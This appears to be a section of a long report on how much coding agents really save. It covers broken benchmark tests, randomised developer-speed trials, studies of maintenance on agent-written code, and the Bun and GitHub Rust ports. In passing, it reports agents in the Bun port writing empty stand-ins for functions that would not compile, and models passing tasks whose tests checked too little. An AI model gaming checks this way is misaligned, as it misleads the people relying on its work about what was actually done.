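The faulty problems were a large share of those the best models had yet to solve. Including seven with other faults, there are 82 of them, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of these and solved every other problem would score about 84%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A forecaster who took that slow rise as a sign that coding agents were reaching a limit would have been misled largely by the faulty problems.

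OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. Agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Experienced engineers also reviewed each suspect task, with five engineers per task, and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

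Some of the broken tasks were unfairly hard because their tests were too strict or their instructions left out a requirement. Others were too easy because their tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose lax testing as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best model's score of 80.3% means about 587 successes, but only 531 tasks are outside the 200 that the auditors considered broken, so it must have passed at least 56 of those 200. It may have passed them because the tests were lax, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because the solution was in its training data.

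Tests can wrongly reject valid solutions and wrongly accept unfinished ones. Together, these errors can leave the total score about right even though the results are wrong about which tasks the agent can do. The two error rates may also change at different speeds as models improve.

OpenAI's audits cast slight doubt on METR's assumption in the March study that maintainers would reject all code that failed the tests. METR checked a few failed pull requests on 27 issues and found acceptable ones for only one issue, but the sample was not random. If strict tests rejected more good code than this check suggests, the agents' overall acceptance rates should be somewhat higher. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing code would stand, because it does not depend on the code that failed.

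### Stricter tests of newer models

The newest model in the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is several generations old. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study with later models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in the results.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers prepared from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed their requirements for merging a solution. Some requirements, such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone, are blockers, and a solution that misses any blocker scores zero. A solution that meets them all is scored on how many of the other criteria it meets, such as readability. Automatic tests and a language model apply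 the criteria to the agents' solutions, without review by the maintainers.

One task was to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The screen output is identical, so a test of it would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker. People who expect the gap to last have this kind of unwritten knowledge in mind, but in this small case an expert wrote it down, and a machine could then check it.

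Opus 4.8 had the best score in June, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have cleared every blocker. That share is still not a merge rate, because a real maintainer might object to something outside the criteria or accept a solution that fails one of them.

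Two models that score close together on one set of tasks can differ a lot when the tasks are larger and the reviewers more demanding. On version 1.1, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes as also checking whether agents looked up solutions online, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind Opus 5.5. On version 2.0, it was 19 points behind.

Public projects are also an incomplete guide to what companies need. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from businesses, including changes to billing and tax calculations like those in the invoicing program. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. Using private code removes most of the risk that a model has seen the answers. But the test had only ten tasks, so two or three unusually hard ones could account for much of the result.

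Maintainers see failures that prepared tasks can't show, because real contributors also choose what to work on. Andrew Lamb reviews code for Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data that had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Other changes hide a symptom without fixing its cause. A benchmark that starts from a real issue with a known fix rules out the first two failures in advance.

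Most of the new pull requests in DataFusion probably came from short instructions to an agent, with little human checking. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb's description is therefore a poor measure of what a careful developer can do with the same agent. It better supports the view that work shifts to people, since creating a pull request now takes far less effort than reviewing one.

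### Speed in real use

Whether an agent saves a developer time depends on how long its code takes to check and fix, as well as how often that code is mergeable at first. METR measured the overall effect in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

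The slowdown in this trial is puzzling because the 18 harder tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted came from two of the same projects. If an agent's draft takes 42 minutes to repair and the whole task takes 78 minutes by hand, the draft should save time. The developers may have lost that time writing instructions, waiting, or reading code they eventually threw away. They also knew their projects well, which gave AI less to add. The trial is good evidence that AI can write code that passes tests without saving developers time, but it covers only experts using tools that are now nearly two years old.

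The developers' mistaken impression is a reason to be careful with surveys. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. It asked about value separately from speed because the two can differ (METR, 2026). Suppose a programmer uses an agent to build a chart in one hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She built it ten times as fast, but if the chart was worth only about two hours of her time, she would never have built it by hand, and she gained about one hour rather than nine.

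METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) published these figures in February but considered them an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

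Trials can miss almost all of AI's benefit if developers hold back the few tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no gain.

Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer who runs two agents at once, or works on something else while an agent is busy, cannot easily say how long each task took. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they lack AI, the tasks they finish by hand will be unusually easy, which makes AI look less useful. METR therefore believes that developers were faster with AI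 in early 2026 than a year before, and that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, though it cannot tell from the trial how much larger.

The pilot from November 2026, which compared people using Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on the same task, avoids much of this problem because participants couldn't hold back a favourite task and didn't have to work without AI. METR reports that the newer model made people 1.8 times as fast. However, this is the gain over an older model, not over having no AI. A forecaster also can't combine the 1.8 with the earlier trials to get a total, because the task was different and no maintainer had to approve the code.

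### From a pass rate to hours of work

A rising pass rate on a sound benchmark is evidence that agents can get more programs to do what the tests require. A labour forecast also requires knowing how much of the passing code is good enough to merge, how long the rest takes to fix, and how long people spend reading all of it.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take 78 minutes by hand. An agent attempts all of them, and someone spends ten minutes reading each attempt. Half of the passing attempts are ready to merge, and the other half take 26 minutes each to fix. The team does the failed tasks by hand. These values are based on METR's two studies, which used different tasks, except for the reading time, which is invented.

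| Attempts that pass the tests | Human time, compared with doing everything by hand |
|---|---|
| 0% | 113% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 29% |

Each gain in the pass rate saves a good deal of work. At 100% the score can rise no further, but the team still spends 29% of its old hours on reading and fixing, not counting any work the code requires after it is merged. If maintainers would accept every passing attempt, the team would spend only 13% of its old hours. If half of the passing attempts still needed fixing and each attempt took 30 minutes to read instead of ten, it would spend 55%. Two agents could therefore both score 100% while one left the team with about four times as much work as the other.

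## What code costs after it is merged

An agent that halves the time to a merge may save little time overall if its code is harder to maintain. Until recently, people debating this risk had to rely on old figures for the cost of finding mistakes late. In 2026, researchers began to publish measurements of what happens to agent-written code after it is merged.

### The price of finding a mistake late

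*Software Engineering Economics*, the 1981 book in which Barry Boehm presented his cone of uncertainty, also shows that the later a team finds a defect, the more it costs to fix. On large projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and delivery. On small projects, it rose much less steeply.

The reasoning behind the curve is that a change takes more work after release. If the accountant asks for quarterly tax totals at the start, the team changes one sentence of the request, but if she asks after the release, the team also has to change the code, the tests and the instructions.

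The first item in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) is that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than one during requirements and design. The same article put the ratio nearer to five to one for small, non-critical systems, according to a post on Slashdot. The highest published range McConnell (2001) had seen was 50 to 200 times, for requirements defects that reach users. His own rule of thumb was 10 to 100 times.

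How much longer a fault takes to fix after release matters a great deal for code written by agents. Suppose a reviewer misses a fault that would have taken ten minutes to fix. The fix would take 20 minutes if fixes take twice as long after release, but nearly 17 hours if they take 100 times as long. At 17 hours each, a few such faults would use up all the time the agent saved.

Boehm's data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. Laurent Bossavit investigated the curve for his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* and concluded that this evidence did not meet any reasonable standard of research. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports that he found Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited, and that one of them showed a two-to-one ratio in the opposite direction.

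Bossavit also criticised how later writers passed the numbers on. One popular chart of a hundredfold rise credits the "IBM Systems Science Institute". According to Slashdot, Bossavit found that this was a training programme for IBM employees and that no data were available to support the chart. Many publications had instead cited a textbook that repeated the figures, which made the figures look better established than they were. *Rubric*, a set of notes on the same history, traces other figures from a project called Safeguard to Boehm's 1981 chart, where it finds no citation for them, and then to a software company's 2003 case study.

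Some versions of the chart also measure different things. Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* gives the labels of two. One shows the cost of fixing a requirements defect, depending on when someone finds it. The other shows the cost of fixing a defect after release, depending on whether the mistake was in the specification, design, code or tests. The first therefore gives no figure for coding mistakes, the kind a coding agent is most likely to make if the request was right.

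In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the badly sourced claim that defects take longer to fix the later they are found. They used data from 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and the stage at which they introduced and removed each defect. The median requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix if a requirements review caught it and 24 minutes if system testing did. For coding mistakes, the median rose from 10 minutes in code review to 16 in acceptance testing, when users try the software before delivery. Times varied so much between defects that only one difference between stages, a threefold increase, was statistically significant.

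Another analysis, ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, fitted a curve to 7,000 defects from one project and found that fixing time rose gently, roughly with the square root of the number of stages between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, a defect found four stages after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found one stage after it.

Menzies and colleagues studied mostly small projects, with a median team of six and a median length of two months. All the teams used a method with frequent reviews, which may have kept down the cost of late fixes. The data end before delivery, so they don't cover the cost of faults once customers have the software. They still count against a general law that late fixes cost far more, because Boehm's curve for large projects had already risen a hundredfold by delivery.

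After delivery, a fault can also do damage that doesn't appear in records of programmers' hours. Fixing the comma fault in the invoice export might take ten minutes even at the end of the tax year, but by then several firms may have filed wrong tax returns. A customer deciding whether to trust an agent should consider that damage, even though it doesn't belong in a forecast of programmers' work.

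### What counts as maintenance

Fixing faults makes up less than half of maintenance. The information systems researcher Burton Swanson named three main kinds of maintenance, and researchers still use his terms: corrective for fixes, adaptive for responses to outside changes such as new tax rules, and perfective for improvements. Later researchers added preventive maintenance, which makes future changes easier, for example by merging two export routines into one.

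*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites Boehm's analysis, in which maintenance accounted for about 70% of the total cost of software. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate of about 90%. Swanson and Bennet Lientz surveyed data-processing departments in the late 1970s and found that maintenance took about half of their staff's time, and that roughly a fifth of that maintenance time went to corrections.

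Estimates of maintenance's share of total software cost can differ widely, partly because the share depends on how long people use the software. If a program costs 30 to build and 10 a year to maintain, maintenance is half of the total after three years, 70% after seven and 90% after 27. A high share can therefore be a sign of success, since people don't usually pay to extend a program that has no users.

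### Whether agents' code needs more fixing

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each line, and what that commit was for. Some projects rewrite their code far more often than others, so Xia and Miller compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project.

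The study found no clear overall difference between how often agents' lines and human lines changed. Agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But corrective changes, most of them bug fixes, were 46% more frequent in agents' lines, or 49% in a second statistical model. The overall rates could still be similar because agents' lines changed less often for other reasons, such as formatting or preparing a release.

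The 46% is a relative increase from a low base. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. The 46% estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 108%.

Agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. For each additional 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed pull requests, the relative maintenance rate was about 6% higher. Reviewers may catch faults that someone would otherwise fix later, but projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways. Xia and Miller examined six project characteristics, including the share of unreviewed pull requests, which together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

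Sawada and colleagues got a more favourable result from a smaller sample. They compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects, and examined the 3,238 commits that later changed them. In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as people's files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's files. The most common changes to agents' files added features.

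Sawada and colleagues note that a file nobody changes may be well written, unused, or so hard to understand that developers avoid it. They also had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because its name does not appear on its commits.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares five agents, of which Codex had the best record. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from agents and 4,027 from people, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. One of its measures is how often someone reverted a change, restoring the earlier code.

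| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change to the same file. Users also choose which agent gets which task. If Codex received easier work, as it may have, its low rate would be weaker evidence about the quality of its code.

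Kraishan also found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per line than human code. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 lines changed, compared with 5.3 for people. But its typical pull request changed 495 lines, while a person's changed 52. At those sizes, both rates come to between two and three follow-up commits per pull request, so most of the apparent tenfold advantage comes from dividing by a larger number of lines.

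### Who does the upkeep

In the study by Sawada and colleagues, people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files and 93% of those to human files. Rahman and colleagues found, in a larger sample, that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. When an agent changed such code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it.

Agents account for more of the upkeep when it is counted in other ways. Another group, whose work Rahman and colleagues discuss, looked only at pull requests that fixed an agent's earlier change within 30 days, and found that the same agent had made about 70% of them. In the projects that Xia and Miller followed, agents made nearly half of the changes to lines that agents had written. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, five months later than Rahman and colleagues' data, so agents may have been taking on more of the upkeep over time, but the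 methods differ too much to confirm a trend.

These shares don't measure labour. A developer may ask an agent to fix a bug, check the result and commit it under her own name, and the commit will count as human. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that named an agent as co-author, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%, but many people who use an agent don't name it. Someone may also have spent an hour reviewing a commit that an agent made alone.

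### Warnings, complexity and faults that stay

Static analysis programs inspect code without running it and flag possible problems, so researchers can use them to look for faults before anyone reports them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to check code before and after each of about 302,600 commits that carried the name of one of five AI assistants. It found 484,366 new problems, spread across about 9% of the commits.

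Most of these problems were minor. Code smells, which are untidy patterns such as unused variables, made up 89.3%, faults that can make a program fail 6.0%, and security weaknesses 4.7%. The same commits also removed old problems, including slightly more code smells than they added. But they added more faults than they removed, and about one and a half times as many security weaknesses.

About 22.7% of the new problems were still in the latest version of the code. The figure was nearly the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) as for those more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that developers usually remove a problem early if they remove it at all, and that the rest can stay for a long time.

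In one case, Devin wrote a line that used an undefined variable called "cache", so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The repair was trivial, but the feature could not work until a maintainer deleted the reference 42 days later.

Liu and colleagues found that AI assistants leave problems behind, but they did not compare these commits with human ones, so their results don't show whether assistants leave more than people do. Studies comparing security weaknesses in agents' and human code conflict. Xia and Miller found 14% more warnings per line in agents' code, and 51% more when counting only serious warnings. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, although the figure for Claude Code was 9.5%. The two studies used different detection tools, and Kraishan counted affected pull requests rather than warnings per line.

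*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined whole projects instead of individual changes. It matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

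The lasting changes were in quality. Static analysis warnings rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 41%. Both are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. When He and colleagues used a second model with stronger controls for that growth, they found no significant effect on warnings, and the estimated increase in the complexity score fell to about 9%. Much of the measured increase therefore came from having more code. Teams still have to maintain that code, but this weakens the evidence that each line was worse.

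The study also examined whether poorer code quality explains why the speed gain faded. Projects slowed down as their code became more complex, but complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the whole gain. The researchers therefore suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Developers who were still adjusting their Cursor settings were still adding code faster. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new, so the fading gain is a poor guide to current tools.

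### How measurement decides the verdict

Rahman and colleagues tested how much the result of a study of merged code depends on what the researchers choose to count. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed the same lines in 88 ways.

Anyone measuring how much of an agent's code gets rewritten has to choose whether to give equal weight to each line or to each pull request. Suppose an agent makes ten pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that nobody ever changes, and the other nine add 100 lines each, all of which someone soon rewrites. The share of the agent's work that people rewrote is 8% if each line counts equally and 90% if each pull request does.

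Researchers also have to decide which files to include. Many projects contain copies of other people's code, and updating a copy can replace thousands of lines at once. These copies and automatically generated files held 34% of the human lines in the sample, but less than 4% of the agents' lines. With these files included, 50% of human lines later changed, compared with 30% without them, so including them makes agents' code look more durable.

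Statistical uncertainty also depends on whether researchers treat each changed line as a separate event. A commit that reformats a folder may change 10,000 lines for a single reason, and a researcher who counts them as 10,000 events will be far too confident in the result. When Rahman and colleagues counted lines separately, they found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only three, no more than they would expect by chance.

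The reason for a change can be just as hard to establish. Many studies sort commits by keywords in their messages, but a message that starts with "fix" may describe a formatting change. Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand and found that keyword rules matched their labels poorly. Language models matched the labels about as well as two people matched each other. After correction for the models' errors, about one change in four fixed a defect, both in code written by agents and in code written by people.

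This choice affected Xia and Miller's main result. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data, the rate of corrective changes to agents' lines was 32% lower with labels based mainly on keywords and 37% higher with labels from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. The original 46% is therefore a rough estimate that needs confirmation, though the repeat does not refute it. Xia and Miller had newer data and used a more careful set of rules, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits.

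For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot in this sample, 24 of the 44 analyses found that the code went unchanged for longer than human code, 19 found no difference, and one found that it was changed sooner. For Devin, 40 of 44 found no difference. However, only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so comparisons within projects could have missed differences smaller than threefold.

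The studies' different units can also explain why Sawada and colleagues found a smaller share of fixes in agents' files while Xia and Miller found more corrective change. Suppose an agent's file and a person's file each have 1,000 lines. One bug fix rewrites 40 lines of the agent's file, and two bug fixes rewrite 13 lines each of the person's. The agent's file then has half as many fixes but about one and a half times as many lines fixed.

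### Building on an agent's code

An experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the same agent the same follow-up task on two versions of a program. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with 1,377 problems adapted from four coding benchmarks. For each problem, they removed the contents of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them from a description. This produced one version with the original human code and one with the agent's, both of which passed the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then tried to solve the original benchmark problem in each version.

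The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two Chinese models on the four benchmarks, for 16 comparisons. The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of them, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% of problems solved to 32.0%. On average, the success rate fell by about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

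In 454 cases, an agent solved the problem with only one version of the code, which was the human version in 64% of cases and the agent-written version in 36%. Agent-written code was therefore a disadvantage on average, but it was often the easier version to build on.

Standard measures of the starting code's complexity and length did not predict which version would cause trouble, although the researchers had expected that they might explain the difference. Small changes in how the code handled bad input were a better predictor. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes a blank. Both pass the existing tests, but a later change may depend on the error. In the invoice export, a missing amount could then reach the accountant as an empty cell, with no warning.

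These differences explain only part of the gap. The researchers used a language model to examine the failures with such changes, and it traced about a fifth of them to the altered behaviour. The result also weakens the case for treating the 41% rise in complexity at projects using Cursor as a direct measure of future cost, at least when agents do the later work.

The human code may have had two advantages unrelated to how easy it is to maintain. The benchmark tests came from developers working with the human version, so they may fit that version better. The models may also have seen some of the human code in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, one of the four benchmarks. Each agent also had only one attempt at each version. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether a programmer would find the agent's code harder to change.

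Patel and colleagues also used only two-step tasks. If each change leaves behind another small difference in behaviour, the disadvantage could grow over dozens of changes, but regular review and refactoring could also keep it small.

### A lifetime cost, worked through

Suppose a product costs 100 over its lifetime, 30 to build and 70 to maintain. A fifth of the maintenance cost, 14, goes on correcting faults. An agent halves the cost of building, but corrective work rises by 46%.

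| Case | Building | Correcting faults | Other maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 14 | 56 | 100 |
| Building costs half as much | 15 | 14 | 56 | 85 |
| Corrective work also rises 46% | 15 | 20.4 | 56 | 91.4 |
| All maintenance then costs half as much | 15 | 10.2 | 28 | 53.2 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for a real product. The 70% share comes from Boehm's era, and the 46% measures how often lines change, not how much the changes cost. The example shows why a large gain in building can lead to a small gain overall. The team saves 15 on building but spends 6.4 of that on extra repairs. Even if building cost nothing, the total would still be about 76.

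The total in the third row is sensitive to the repair figure, which is uncertain. Across Xia and Miller's confidence interval of 2% to 108%, the total ranges from about 85, where the team keeps almost all of its saving, to about 100, where it saves nothing.

The example also assumes that other maintenance costs the same as before. If agents write more code for the same features, programmers may have more to read whenever they change anything. If the extra reading made all the maintenance in the third row 20% more expensive, the total would rise to about 107, which is higher than the total without AI.

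The saving is much larger for short-lived software. If building accounts for 70 of the original 100 and maintenance for 30, the same changes in building and repair costs reduce the total to about 68. A company that uses agents to build a website for a three-month campaign could therefore save nearly a third of the cost. A bank that uses the same agents on a payment system it will run for 20 years might save very little until the agents also make maintenance cheaper. If rewriting code becomes cheap enough to replace much of its maintenance, more software will be like the campaign website, with most of its cost in building.

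## Whether agents can finish and keep up a whole product

In 2026 several teams published accounts of agents building or rebuilding whole programs of 100,000 lines or more. These accounts cover parts of the last-mile gap that a single pull request cannot, such as the time between a merge and a release and the faults users find afterwards. Companies tend to publicise their successes, though, so these cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of what usually happens.

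### Bun: 11 days to merge, 14 weeks to release

Bun is a program that runs, tests and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026), describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's product, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

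He wanted to get rid of a persistent type of bug. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and a program can crash if it releases the same memory twice or uses it after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. When the agents had translated everything, none of it worked. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and went through the failing tests.

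For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents, read their output and changed their instructions. At one stage, for example, agents were writing empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

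The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could run on both the old program and the new one because it is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. The suite makes more than a million checks on each major operating system. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed with none deleted or skipped.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the faults in a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's developers, but the objection is a good one. Part of the answer is that a translation mistake often breaks something that used to work, which a large test suite is good at catching. The old memory bugs mostly appeared in unusual conditions that no test reproduced.

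The tests missed some translation mistakes. By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults in things that worked before), and his team had fixed them all. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Sumner wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release the code when he merged it. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that Sumner and his team then announced and missed, starting with 7 July. According to the team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), the first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August, 109 days after the port began. The merge came only a tenth of the way through that period.

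The port wasn't the only cause of the delay, so this is a less clear example of the ninety-ninety rule than it looks. The same release added many features and, together with earlier updates, fixed more than 2,900 issues. Even 109 days is less than a third of the year Sumner expected a manual port to take.

### What happened to Bun afterwards

Two weeks after the release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues. Its notes label at least eight of them as regressions in version 1.4.0. In one, Bun gave up too early on web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less. The next update fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced, one of which was a memory leak, according to Bun's release notes. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported 166 more fixes.

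These totals are a poor measure of the port's quality because they include old bugs and faults in new features, and because a program with millions of users attracts many reports. But they show that maintenance continued at a high rate after the agents had supposedly finished.

Outside tests support Sumner's main claim, that the Rust version handles memory better. Prisma, a database company, ran a script that had exposed a leak. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one never used more than about 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds. Prisma also found that its database connections now recovered after a pause instead of locking up. Anthropic was already shipping the new Bun to its own customers by July, and Sumner says that barely any of them noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed that month that it was shipping when he found the names of 563 Rust files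 in his copy of Claude Code.

The full cost is less clear. Lockwood (2026) notes in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the $165,000 appears to exclude the computers that ran the tests, and that Anthropic's staff and agents kept working on the code after the merge. He calculates that the total would approach $800,000 by late July if the work still cost $10,000 a day, but the daily figure is a guess.

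Lockwood also counted the open pull requests from the account that Bun's agents use. The count rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests in the whole project. Some may be duplicates or experiments that nobody intends to merge. Still, the backlog is what the weak-link model predicts when agents propose changes faster than a team can decide on them.

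### GitHub: one part at a time

GitHub also moved a large program to Rust, but gradually. The program was the Copilot runtime, the software that carries out the work of GitHub's coding agent. The new version has about 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. The team let Rust code and the existing program call each other, so it could replace one part at a time and keep releasing new versions. It checked the changes with automated tests and human review.

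That is more than 6,000 lines per pull request on average. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need 1,600 hours, or 40 full working weeks, to read all the pull requests. Unless several people shared that reading, the reviewers must have relied heavily on the tests.

Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, examines the headlines that credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and he thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The $120,000 covers only the AI, not his pay or his colleagues' time.

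Bun's developers switched languages all at once and GitHub's switched gradually, but both took about 15 weeks from the start to a finished release. The main difference was that GitHub's team tested and released its code as it went along. The programs are too different to conclude much from the similar totals, but a forecaster who heard only about Bun's 11 days would have expected GitHub to be far slower.

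Both ports were also much faster than rewrites used to be. Gergely explains in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* why a rewrite that a team expects to take nine months can take more than two years. Other programmers keep adding features to the old program, and the team has to add them to the new one too. If the old program gains two months of new work every three months, a nine-month rewrite takes 27 months. If agents can do nine months of this work in two weeks, catching up adds less than a day. Agents that only doubled the team's speed would cut the 27 months to about seven, so even a moderate gain can make a rewrite practical.

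### A compiler and a browser

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Anthropic's C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. Much of the world's basic software is written in C. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

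Each agent chose its next problem without direction from Carlini, who spent most of his effort on the tests they used to check their progress. Those tests were not enough when the agents started compiling Linux, because all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had the agents' compiler handle a small, randomly chosen set of the Linux files and used GCC, an established C compiler, for the others. If Linux failed to run, the fault had to involve the files in that set. Agents with different sets could work on different bugs.

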